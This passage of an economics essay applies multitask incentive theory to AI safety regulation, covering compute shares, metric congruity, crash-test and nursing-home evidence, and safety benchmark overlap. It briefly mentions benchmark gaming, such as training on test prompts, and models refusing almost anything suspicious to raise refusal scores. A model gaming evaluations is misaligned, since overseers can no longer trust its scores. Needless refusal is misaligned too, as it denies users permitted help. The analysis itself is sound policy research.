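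Balancing the safety metrics does not solve this problem. Suppose the reward is 10 for misuse training, 10 for deception testing and 12 for capability work, and every pair of tasks competes for effort with the same strength, 0.8. The developer then does 0.77 units of each safety task and 10.8 of capability work. The two safety tasks get equal effort, but each gets only about a seventh of the 5.56 units it would get without capability work.

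The market's reward for capability work may also be rising. AP (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If researchers get more capability out of each hour or chip, the marginal reward goes up. The same tools may also speed up safety research, and then the balance depends on which kind of work gains more.

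Figures on how developers divide their resources are scarce. Anthropic estimated that its own safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such figures and letting outside evaluators monitor them. Its other two measures are how much AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents, so none of the three covers how staff divide their time.

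Gan also cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes both safety and capability work. Gan's own model assumes that capability research gets 50% of computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%. For comparison, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years.

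The small share of computing power that goes to safety research is consistent with a market that pays more for capability than for safety, but also with safety research needing less computing power, since some of it needs many people and few chips. The share therefore does not prove that capability work has displaced safety work. It also leaves out safety costs that arise outside research. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), for example, describes monitoring that is expensive however much a company spends on safety research.

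Older evidence suggests which safety work is most neglected. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, and 24% were about interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Only one paper was about model organisms, models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise harmful to test remedies. None dealt with the risks of several AI systems interacting.

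Delaney and colleagues considered whether reputation, regulation and usefulness to products give companies an incentive to do safety research. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make models more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to fund some of it. Research on model organisms has much less commercial benefit. Paper counts are a poor measure of effort because companies keep some research private, and these counts are more than two years old. Still, they are consistent with the idea that capability work competes least with safety research that also improves products.

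### Restricting the competing work

A regulator can also increase safety effort by making capability work less attractive. If it limits capability effort to 5 units in the example, the marginal cost of safety work becomes $t_2 + 0.8 \times 5$. Setting this equal to the unchanged reward of 10 gives 6 units of safety work, up from 1.1. The table compares this limit with a higher reward that produces the same safety effort.

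| Marginal rewards (capability, safety) | Capability effort | Safety effort | Developer's return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 11.1 | 1.1 | 72.2 |
| 12 and 9.6 | 12 | 0 | 72.0 |
| 12 and 10, with capability limited to 5 | 5 | 6 | 65.5 |
| 12 and 11.76 | 7.2 | 6 | 78.5 |

Both methods work. The higher reward costs the regulator more and leaves the developer better off than before. The limit leaves the developer worse off and reduces capability work more. A regulator with little money to offer therefore has a reason to prefer the limit.

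Holmström and Milgrom study such restrictions for an employee who can also do personal business at work. Each hour on the main job is worth $p$ to the employer and pays the employee $\alpha$, which is normally less than $p$ because the employer measures performance imperfectly. The employee continues with a personal task until another hour of it is worth only $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is low, the employee spends long hours on personal business, including some hours worth far less than $p$.

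In the model, the employer can allow or forbid a personal task but cannot limit the hours spent on it. The employer should allow the task only if the hours the employee would spend on it are worth more than $p$ on average. The employee's own gain counts in this comparison, because the employer can recover it by paying a lower fixed wage.

Restrictions therefore matter more where performance is hard to measure. Noisy measurement lowers the best $\alpha$, so the employee would spend longer on each personal task, and more of those tasks would fail the test. This is why a salesperson on commission should have more freedom during working hours than an official on a fixed salary. Holmström and Milgrom offer it as one explanation for why electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff when individual sales were hard to measure. A company can more easily stop its own employees from selling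 other firms' products.

The same reasoning applies to AI when scores are a poor measure of the work the regulator values, as with deception. A regulator that can offer only a weak reward for such work has more reason to restrict the work that competes with it. Capability work can be restricted for this reason even though it is highly valuable. Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer may have to forbid the more valuable of two personal tasks, because the employee is more tempted to spend too long on it.

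Their model does not cover partial limits, however. They assume that banning an activity is easier than monitoring how much of it people do, and observe that many offices forbid personal calls outright instead of limiting them to 2% of working hours. Current proposals for AI would allow some capability work and limit the rest, so someone would have to measure it.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips and disclose how much computing power goes to capability work. They argue that determined companies could evade their basic method, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing power, the error is much smaller than the 66% that goes to capability work in their illustration, but about as large as the whole safety share in Anthropic's estimate. In that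 case, an auditor could enforce a limit on capability work much more reliably than a minimum for safety work.

Companies could also relabel capability work to escape a limit on it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can cleanly separate work that improves capabilities from work that does not. They would rather count some harmless work as capability work than let real capability work escape the limit, while still leaving companies room for safety research. As a result, some safety research will fall under the limit.

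Outside inspection helps only if inspectors can use what they see. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A regulator with legal powers might learn as much or more, but the public would have to trust its judgement.

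Limiting results instead of effort avoids some of this monitoring. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. This would give developers a commercial reason to do safety work, since progress on it would allow more capability work. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company at its limit could move staff and chips to that stage, in which case the limit would not free much effort for safety.

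Even a perfectly enforced limit on capability work might not help safety much. The example has only two tasks, so effort that leaves one tends to go to the other, but a real company can also use spare chips to serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capability work falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, and customers then get 51%. Customers had at most 34% before, so they get at least 17 of the 46 percentage points freed.

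The restriction also has drawbacks for the public. Gan notes that slowing capability research delays better models and keeps society longer at each level of capability, with whatever dangers that level brings. In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety, and using more of it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. That result holds for a moderate limit on what customers can lose, and Gan finds a stronger case for cutting capability research when customers have already given up a lot. The result does at least show that extra computing power for safety can come from somewhere other than capability work.

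The most serious objection is that safety research may need capable models. With −0.5 in place of 0.8, the tasks help each other, and rewards of 12 and 10 lead the developer to do 22.7 units of capability work and 21.3 of safety work. Limiting capability effort to 5 would then cut safety effort by about two-fifths, to 12.5, whereas the same limit multiplies safety effort when the tasks compete. Researchers can learn much from existing models, so a temporary limit need not stop their work. But some failures may appear only in more capable models, and researchers cannot study those failures until such models exist.

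## Adding metrics

A regulator that wants more of some neglected work can measure it and reward the result. In the two-task example, a developer that earns 10 for misuse training does no deception testing until the reward for testing exceeds 8, so a new deception metric with a marginal reward of 5 would not change the developer's behavior. The marginal reward on a new metric therefore has to be nearly as high as on the existing one. The new metric also has to respond to work that the existing metrics miss, which many new metrics fail to do.

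### Measuring the match between metrics and value

Congruity is how closely the pattern of effort a set of metrics rewards matches the pattern that is valuable. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie analysed it in a 1994 accounting paper, and the economist George Baker later measured it for a single metric as the cosine of the angle between the two patterns. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) extended Baker's measure to any number of metrics.

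Budde's model is simpler than the two-task example. The agent is risk-neutral, so noise causes no loss. Each task's cost is half the square of the effort spent on it, regardless of the effort spent on other tasks. A task that no metric rewards gets no effort, but rewarding other tasks does not draw effort away from it. The model therefore shows what a set of metrics leaves out, but not how strongly tasks compete.

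Let $d$ list the value of a unit of effort on each task, and let $y_j$ list the points that a unit of effort on each task adds to metric $j$. The marginal rewards are then the weighted sum $w = \alpha_1 y_1 + \alpha_2 y_2 + \dots$ With these costs, the marginal cost of a task equals the effort on it, so the developer's efforts equal its marginal rewards, $t = w$. The regulator would like efforts of exactly $d$. If it gets $t$ instead, the surplus (the value of the work minus its cost) falls short of the best possible by

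$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|d - t|^2,$$

which is half the squared distance between the two lists when they are plotted as points in space.

The regulator's problem is now one of geometry. Changing the weight on a single metric moves $t$ along a line, and two different metrics let it reach any point on a plane. The best weights take it to the point on that line or plane that is closest to $d$. This point, $y^0$, is the projection of $d$, where a perpendicular dropped from $d$ lands. Budde's congruity index compares its squared length with that of $d$:

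$$\varphi = \frac{|y^0|^2}{|d|^2} = \frac{d'Y(Y'Y)^{-1}Y'd}{d'd}$$

Here $Y$ is a table with one column $y_j$ for each metric. The first-best surplus is the most that any scheme could achieve, and the index is the share of it that the best weights can reach. This share equals the squared cosine of the angle between $y^0$ and $d$. An index of 1 means some set of weights rewards exactly the right pattern of effort, and 0 means no weights produce any surplus.

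### Duplicates, near-duplicates and gaming

Suppose misuse training, deception testing and research on the model's internals are equally valuable. Then $d = (1, 1, 1)$ and the first-best surplus is 1.5. The table shows how much of this surplus can be achieved with different metrics. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Metrics | Best weights | Efforts (misuse, deception, internals) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
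| One that tracks misuse training | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| The same, plus an exact duplicate | any two that add up to 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| The same, plus one that tracks deception testing | 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 |
| The same, plus a near-duplicate | −9 and 10 | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 |
| One that gaming raises as much as misuse training does | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0, and 0.5 of gaming | 1/6 |
| The same, plus a measure of gaming | 1 and −1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |

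An exact duplicate of a test rewards the same work as the original, so adding it leaves the index unchanged. It can still reduce noise, because giving each test a weight of one half halves the variance of the reward if their noise is independent and of the same size.

The near-duplicate is a second misuse test that also includes a few prompts on which a deceptive model might slip up. A unit of misuse training raises its score by 1 point, and a unit of deception testing raises it by 0.1. It scores as well on the index as a dedicated deception metric. But to raise the reward for deception testing to 1, the regulator has to give this metric a weight of 10, and then give the original metric a weight of −9 to bring the reward for misuse training back down to 1.

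Those weights magnify noise. If the metrics have separate noise of equal size, the variance of the reward is $9^2 + 10^2 = 181$ times that of a single metric with a weight of 1. For the two distinct metrics, it is only twice as large. This difference would not matter to Budde's agent, but a risk-averse developer might want 0.005 for each unit of variance. The compensation for risk would then be 0.01 for the distinct pair and 0.905 for the near-duplicate pair, which is more than the 0.5 of surplus that the second metric adds. A regulator that has to provide this compensation would choose less extreme weights and accept less deception testing.

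The weights also magnify mistakes. If a unit of misuse training actually adds 1.1 points to the second test instead of 1, the reward for misuse training doubles to 2. The developer then does too much of it, and the surplus falls back to a third of the first best, its level without the second test. A 10% error in the other direction lowers the surplus by the same amount. A rule that penalises a developer for every point it gains on an ordinary misuse test would also be hard to defend.

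In the model, gaming is a fourth activity that takes effort but has no value. If it raises the refusal metric as much as real misuse training does, the developer splits its effort equally between them, and the index falls to 1/6. If inspectors can measure the gaming, for instance by counting how many test prompts appear in the training data, the regulator can pay 1 for the refusal score and charge 1 for the gaming, which restores the index to 1/3. The gaming measure would have an index of 0 on its own, yet it adds more than a second refusal test would. But it works only for gaming that inspectors can detect. If they miss another equally effective method, the index falls back to 1/6.

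For a regulator seeking balance, the index is limited by its assumption that values add up, which means a unit of deception testing is worth the same however much misuse training the developer does. If all three tasks competed as strongly as in the two-task example (0.8), a single metric would reach 87% of the first-best surplus, and two would reach 96%. A developer that does none of the other tasks can easily do more of the paid one, and when values add up, it hardly matters which of three close substitutes it does. Adding metrics to spread effort more evenly therefore makes most sense if each kind of safety work loses value without the others.

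### When a scorecard is balanced

Budde developed the index to study the balanced scorecard, a management tool that Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992. The scorecard sets financial results beside measures of a firm's longer-term prospects, such as customer surveys. Kaplan and Norton worried that if a formula based pay on these measures, managers could earn a lot by excelling on a few and neglecting the rest.

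Budde defines a set of metrics as balanced if no change in effort can move one metric while leaving the other metrics and the total value unchanged. A set with metrics only for misuse training and deception testing is not balanced. A developer that moves a unit of effort from research on model internals to misuse training raises the misuse metric, while the deception metric and the total value stay the same. If a third metric tracked the research, the same move would lower it, and the set would be balanced.

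Budde proves that a balanced scorecard permits the first best. Take any metric $k$. By the definition, a change in effort that affects neither the total value nor the other metrics cannot affect metric $k$ either. In linear algebra, this means that $y_k$ is a weighted sum of $d$ and the lists for the other metrics:

$$y_k = \lambda_d\, d + \sum_{j \neq k} \lambda_j\, y_j$$

If $\lambda_d$ is not zero, rearranging gives

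$$d = \frac{1}{\lambda_d}\, y_k - \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_d}\, y_j.$$

The coefficients on the right are weights that reward exactly the valuable pattern of effort, so the index is 1. With these weights, a manager who neglects part of the job can gain from it only by luck, and Budde concludes that Kaplan and Norton's worry has no basis in the theory.

The condition on $\lambda_d$ is easy to overlook. Two exact duplicates satisfy the definition of balance, since no effort can move one without the other, but in the case above they reach only a third of the surplus. Budde states the result for all balanced scorecards, but it also requires what he calls minimality, which rules out duplicates because no metric's list can be a weighted sum of the others' lists. In a scorecard that is both minimal and balanced, every metric gets a nonzero weight.

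There can be fewer metrics than tasks. One metric that rose equally with all three kinds of safety work would be enough. But every valuable task must move some metric, and this is the assumption an AI regulator is least likely to satisfy. If research on model internals moves none, adding more misuse and deception metrics cannot raise the index above 2/3. Where tasks compete, the extra metrics may also draw effort away from that research.

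The regulator must also be able to base the reward on every metric. Budde points out that accounting standards make financial results verifiable in court, while customer surveys have no comparable standards. Removing one metric from a minimal, balanced scorecard always makes the first best unattainable, but the resulting loss can be small. In Budde's example, two tasks are equally valuable. One metric gains 2 points from the first task and 1 from the second, and another responds only to the second. If a contract can use only the first metric, the index falls from 1 to 0.9. AI regulators will often face this problem because some of the best evidence is confidential, like much of what METR saw at Anthropic.

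Budde proposes rewarding such evidence at the principal's discretion. In the example, a discretionary bonus must be worth 1 if it is the agent's only incentive, but only 0.1 if it tops up a formula based on the usable metric. A smaller bonus is more credible because the principal saves less by breaking the promise to pay it. With a regulator, companies might worry more about favouritism than about broken promises, but keeping the discretionary part small would limit favouritism too.

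Noise is the remaining problem, since Budde mostly assumes that it is harmless. Thiele (2009), in *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies*, shows that combining enough informative metrics can produce undistorted effort, but that this is optimal only if the same combination also makes the evaluation as precise as possible. The near-duplicate pair shows how much these two aims can differ. A regulator should also be careful about merging scores before studying them. Yoo, in *Sufficient Aggregation of Performance Measures*, finds that combined scores can preserve all the statistical information only if there are at least as many of them as tasks.

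New metrics also cost money to develop. In the three-task case, each dedicated metric adds 0.5 to the surplus, so it is worth developing only if it costs less than 0.5. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) compares a principal that invests in its own measurement with one that hires a supervisor to measure performance. The supervisor also needs an incentive, because the principal cannot see how hard the supervisor works. Thiele finds that hiring a supervisor is generally better when the existing metrics match value poorly, as long as the supervisor measures precisely enough. By this argument, an AI regulator with poor tests has more reason to hire outside auditors than one with good tests.

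### Evidence from nursing homes and crash tests

Thiele also cites a case in which better measurement moved effort away from other valued work. In the early 1990s, the University of Rochester's business school changed how it evaluated and rewarded its professors. Teaching improved significantly, but research output declined.

The evidence from nursing homes is much more detailed. In April 2002, the American government began publishing a few comparable quality measures for homes in six pilot states, and it extended the scheme nationwide that November. Inspectors already checked about 190 aspects of each home and issued a citation for each one that fell below the minimum standard, but families found these results hard to compare. Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* compares changes in the pilot states with changes elsewhere, using 5,434 homes inspected between January and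 September 2002.

The share of residents with bladder or bowel problems, one of the published measures, fell by about 1 percentage point relative to the other states, compared with an average of 4.6%. Three of the other published measures did not change significantly. Total citations rose by about 1.2 per inspection, compared with an average of 6.7. About 1.0 of that increase was in quality of life and administration, which the published measures did not cover. These estimates are for for-profit homes, but Lu found no significant difference in how nonprofit homes responded.

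Citations for unpublished aspects of medical care hardly changed. Lu tentatively suggests that some of this care shares work with the published measures, and that the benefit of this overlap offset the competition for nurses' time. Quality of life and administration had less in common with those measures, so the competition outweighed any such benefit. Adding a metric may therefore harm mainly the tasks that share little work with it.

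*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found no evidence that nursing homes reduced the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they moved effort between tasks. It is unclear whether residents were worse off overall, because the published measures may have been the ones that mattered most for their health. The comparison of citations also covers only the first few months, before homes had much time to hire or reorganise.

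The government later gave the neglected results more prominence. The five-star rating introduced in 2008 drew heavily on inspection citations, as Lu (2023) told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu*. Homes can game inspections too. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, find that homes increase their effort for inspections and reduce it afterwards, although the ratings still predict which homes are better. A metric that responds partly to gaming can therefore still be useful for comparing organisations, even if it overstates how good they all are.

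Crash tests show what can happen when a tester adds the missing metric. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that rates cars, introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's front strikes a barrier at 40 miles per hour. It tested only the driver's side, because cars always have a driver but often carry no passenger. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles after the test began, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned the top rating, "good".

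IIHS then crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had a good rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's side than it had into the driver's, and the door opened. Toyota replied, in *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*, that it had improved the car's performance in the test without waiting to re-engineer both sides. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly.

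An older test suggests that the gap was due more to incentives than to engineering. In that test, 40% of the car's front hits the barrier, and the RAV4 and a Honda CR-V protected passengers about as well as drivers. Countries that drive on the left, where the driver sits on the other side, also use the older test, so companies that sell the same model worldwide already had a reason to strengthen both sides, whereas no other organisation ran the newer test. Two cars are a small sample, but one of them had the largest gap.

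This is still weaker evidence of diversion than the nursing homes provide. Carmakers neglected the passenger's side, but IIHS's results do not show that it became less safe after 2012.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reported that from the 2018 model year, a car needed a good or acceptable result on that side to win the institute's highest award. In The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), an IIHS engineer said that many cars in the first group already had better passenger airbags, apparently designed for the new test and for one that the government was considering. The institute had published its trial results a year earlier, which gave the industry time to prepare.

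By 2023, virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both the driver's and passenger's sides, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). When the programme began, only about 10% earned one on the driver's side. Drivers of vehicles with a good rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles with a poor one, so the test was measuring a real difference in safety. Adding the passenger-side rating as a second metric probably worked so well partly because carmakers could reuse what they had learned on the driver's side.

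The same problem then appeared in the back seat. *Revised Crash Test Highlights SUVs' Lagging Rear Passenger Protection* reports that when IIHS updated its older test for the first time since 1995, only two of 15 small SUVs protected rear passengers well enough for a good rating. A car has two sides and a few seats, so testers can eventually cover them all, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI model can fail.

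### How much AI safety benchmarks overlap

An AI regulator adding a benchmark needs to know whether the new one would reward different work from those already in use. *Safetywashing* (2024) measured how closely safety scores follow general ability. It combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ability benchmarks into one capability score for each model, then correlated these with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rank the models identically, and −1 means that they rank them in opposite order.

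About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with ability, including TruthfulQA (0.81), which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS (0.82), which tests moral knowledge. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.43. For avoiding sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer, the correlation was −0.67, so more capable models tended to do worse. These models are long out of date, and the figures may be different for current ones.

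If scores on a safety benchmark rise with ability, capability work raises them too, so the benchmark has much the same flaw as the metric that can be gamed. A regulator could correct for this by giving ability a negative weight, in effect comparing each model with others of similar ability. *Safetywashing* recommends building the correction into the benchmark, because researchers tend to drop it when it is optional.

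In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined how much safety benchmarks overlap by running eight of them on up to 192 models. Three underlying factors explained 77% of the variation between models, while a single factor explained 47%. A regulator that used all eight benchmarks would therefore get about as much information as three separate scores would provide, and would lose a lot of it by combining them into one safety score.

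HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so adding one to the other would be close to adding a duplicate. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. OR-Bench-Hard would be the more useful addition because, much like the measure of gaming in the three-task case, it penalises developers who raise a model's refusal score by making it refuse almost anything suspicious.

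Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness about refusals. TruthfulQA would therefore add separate information to a set of refusal tests. But in 2024, scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA mostly tracked ability, so the information it adds may have little to do with safety.

Low correlations between benchmarks can be misleading for the same reason. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, on 53 models. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. They may define the concept differently, or some may measure something else. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ as their only bias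 benchmark when they release a commercial model.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, overlap even less. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks and no evidence of a common safety factor, although its main comparison covered just 18 models. A regulator cannot assume that a good score on one of these tests predicts good scores on the others, which is a reason to use several. But noise also lowers correlations, so the regulator should first check that each test gives similar results when repeated.

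All these studies compare finished models, whereas congruity depends on how scores change with effort. Two benchmarks might have a correlation of 0.89 because careful developers do both kinds of safety work, even if each kind raises only one score. In that case both metrics would be worth having, despite looking like duplicates. To find out, someone could train copies of the same model, put extra effort into a different kind of work for each copy, and record which scores change. Developers probably make similar comparisons already when they choose training methods, so a regulator could start by asking for those results.

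## Changing the weights

Even when every task has a metric, the developer may neglect one of the tasks if the regulator weights the metrics badly. If the tasks do not compete for the developer's effort, the regulator can weight each metric by the value of the work and reduce the weight if the metric is unreliable. If they do compete, the best weight on one metric also depends on how noisy the others are, and the regulator needs to know the developer's costs to work it out.

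### The best weights for noisy metrics

Holmström and Milgrom look for the weights that maximise the benefit of the work, minus its cost and the charge for risk. Suppose that one unit of effort adds one point to its own metric, so that weights and marginal rewards are the same. If the developer does some of every task, the best weights are

$$\alpha = (I + r\,[C_{ij}]\,\Sigma)^{-1} B'$$

Here $B'$ lists each task's marginal benefit, the value to the regulator of one more unit of that task. The table $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each metric's noise, and $r$ is the developer's risk aversion. The table $[C_{ij}]$ shows how much one more unit of task $j$ adds to the marginal cost of task $i$. In the two-task example, its entries are 1 for a task's effect on its own marginal cost and 0.8 for its effect on the other task's. $I$ is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.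 Without noise or risk aversion, only $I$ remains in the brackets, and each weight equals the marginal benefit.

If the tasks do not affect each other's costs and their noise is independent, the formula splits into a separate one for each task:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{B_i}{1 + r\,C_{ii}\,\sigma_i^2}$$

More noise, more risk aversion, or a larger $C_{ii}$ lowers the weight. A larger $C_{ii}$ makes the marginal cost rise faster, so the developer responds less to a reward and the regulator gets less work in return for the risk it imposes.

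Suppose one more unit of either task is worth 10. Let the noise penalty, risk aversion times variance, be 0.1 for the refusal metric and 1 for the deception metric. Separate tasks would get weights of 10/1.1 = 9.09 and 10/2 = 5. With the costs of the two-task example, the formula instead gives two linked equations:

$$1.1\,\alpha_1 + 0.8\,\alpha_2 = 10, \qquad 0.08\,\alpha_1 + 2\,\alpha_2 = 10.$$

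The best weights are 5.62 on misuse training and 4.78 on deception testing. The first equation shows why the weight on misuse training is so much lower than 9.09. To get one more unit of misuse training without losing any testing, the regulator has to raise the reward for training by 1. It also has to raise the reward for testing by 0.8, because the extra training makes testing harder. Both increases make the developer's reward depend more on luck. The extra unit adds $\alpha_1$ in effort, $0.1\,\alpha_1$ in risk from the refusal metric and $0.8\,\alpha_2$ in risk from the deception metric, and at the best weights these add up to the 10 that the unit is worth.

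| Tasks and noise penalties | Best weights (misuse training, deception testing) | Efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Competing, no noise | 10 and 10 | 5.56 and 5.56 |
| Competing, 0.1 and 0.1 | 8.47 and 8.47 | 4.71 and 4.71 |
| Competing, 0.1 and 1 | 5.62 and 4.78 | 4.99 and 0.78 |
| Separate, 0.1 and 1 | 9.09 and 5 | 9.09 and 5 |
| Complements (−0.5), 0.1 and 1 | 11.49 and 5.29 | 18.9 and 14.7 |

When the deception metric's noise penalty rises from 0.1 to 1, the best weight on the refusal metric falls from 8.47 to 5.62, even though the refusal metric hasn't changed. A regulator that ignored the competition between the two tasks would set weights of 9.09 on the refusal metric and 5 on the deception metric, and would get 9.09 units of misuse training and no deception testing. The developer would still bear the risk from noise in the deception metric and would want 12.5 in compensation. If the tasks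 are complements, the best weight on misuse training is higher than its full benefit of 10, because the training also makes testing easier.

These weights are best for a regulator that wants both tasks done, but a regulator may not want both. Suppose each unit of either task is worth 10, regardless of the mix. Weights of 5.62 and 4.78 would then leave a surplus of 28.9 after costs and risk, while paying 9.09 for misuse training and nothing for deception testing would leave 45.5. Holmström and Milgrom point out that an incentive can involve a kind of fixed cost. Here, a developer already doing 9.09 units of misuse training will not start testing until testing pays 7.27, and a weight that high on the noisy metric adds a risk cost of about 26. On these assumptions, the regulator should pay for both tasks only if the deception metric's noise penalty is below about 0.15.

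The case for 5.62 and 4.78 therefore depends on misuse training losing much of its value without some deception testing. In that case, the benefits of 10 and 10 apply only to the next unit at the chosen mix. The formula no longer applies once the deception metric's noise penalty exceeds about 1.4, because it would then require a negative amount of testing.

### Developers with hidden costs

A small change can also make the best weights in the example fail. Their ratio is 0.85, and the developer stops testing when it falls to 0.8. That happens if deception testing costs just over 6% more than the regulator believed, or if customers add about 0.35 to the reward for misuse training. In *Multitask principal-agent problems*, Bond and Gomes (2009) find the same weakness in a different model, which could describe a manager overseeing several projects. The best contracts in that model are generally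 "fragile", meaning that a small change in circumstances can make the agent's effort collapse. Agents in that model also concentrate their effort on too few tasks.

A regulator could avoid the edge by choosing weights closer to each other, at the price of more risk. But it also has to know where the edge is, and that differs between developers. Take two developers, A and B, with opposite costs, as in the model of Ederer and colleagues, and let the tasks be perfect substitutes. A finds a unit of deception testing 1.2 times as costly as a unit of misuse training, and B finds the reverse:

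$$C_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1 + 1.2\,t_2)^2, \qquad C_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.2\,t_1 + t_2)^2.$$

The regulator wants balanced effort from both developers but cannot tell which is which. When both tasks have a weight of 10, A does 10 units of misuse training and no testing, and B does the reverse. Raising the weight on testing to 12 makes the two tasks equally attractive to A, which can then do 4.55 units of each. But it makes testing even more attractive to B, which does 12 units of testing and still no training.

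The regulator might offer two schemes, one with weights of 10 and 12 and another with weights of 12 and 10, and let each developer choose. A gains 50 after effort costs from the scheme designed for it, but 72 from the other scheme, where it does only misuse training at a reward of 12. B has the same reason to choose the scheme designed for A, so both specialise.

Adding a fixed payment to one scheme does not help. A little algebra shows why no menu of this kind can work, as Ederer and colleagues prove. Let A's scheme have a fixed part $f_A$ and weights $a$ and $1.2a$, and let B's have a fixed part $f_B$ and weights $1.2b$ and $b$. Each developer chooses its own scheme only if

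$$f_A + 0.5\,a^2 \ge f_B + 0.72\,b^2, \qquad f_B + 0.5\,b^2 \ge f_A + 0.72\,a^2.$$

The left side of each condition is the developer's gain from working as intended, and the right side is its gain from taking the other scheme and doing only its cheaper task. Adding the two conditions cancels the fixed parts and leaves $0.5(a^2+b^2) \ge 0.72(a^2+b^2)$, which is impossible if either scheme rewards any work. The charge for risk does not change this, because it is the same for both developers under a given scheme and so cancels too. Asking developers about their costs would not help either, because each would gain by giving the other's answer.

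Ederer and colleagues propose choosing at random which metric gets the higher weight, and not telling the developer the result until it has done the work. A risk-averse developer then spreads its effort across the metrics to insure itself against either result, but the scheme also makes it bear more risk.

If the tasks compete less than perfectly, the split is less extreme but still lopsided. In the two-task example, if deception testing costs the developer 1.2 times as much as misuse training, equal weights of 10 lead the developer to do 9.26 units of misuse training and 0.77 of deception testing. A developer with the opposite costs does the reverse. This matters less when developers can share the work. If one company publishes its research on deception and another its research on misuse, both can use the results. But repairs to a particular model help only that model, so each developer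 needs to make repairs of both kinds.

### Metrics that developers can game

Gaming is a reason for any developer to reduce a metric's weight, but noise is a reason only for a developer who dislikes risk. Holmström and Milgrom note that one can replace the noise in their model with manipulation that wastes resources, and that with the right cost of manipulation, the best incentives are exactly the same.

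Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how much a decision-maker should rely on a score that people can game. Their examples include search engines and lenders. In AI terms, let $\eta$ be the score a developer would get without gaming and $\gamma$ its gaming ability. If the regulator's assessment rises by $b$ for each point of the score, the developer games in proportion to $b$, and the score becomes

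$$x = \eta + b\,\gamma.$$

If every developer had the same gaming ability, gaming would add the same amount to every score and the regulator could subtract it. The difficulty comes from differences in ability, because a high score may then belong to a safe model or to a skilled gamer. When gaming ability is unrelated to $\eta$, the average squared error of the regulator's assessment, as a share of the variance of $\eta$, is

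$$(1-b)^2 + k\,b^4,$$

where $k$ is the variance of gaming ability divided by the variance of $\eta$. The first part is the error from responding too little to real differences, and the second is the error from gaming.

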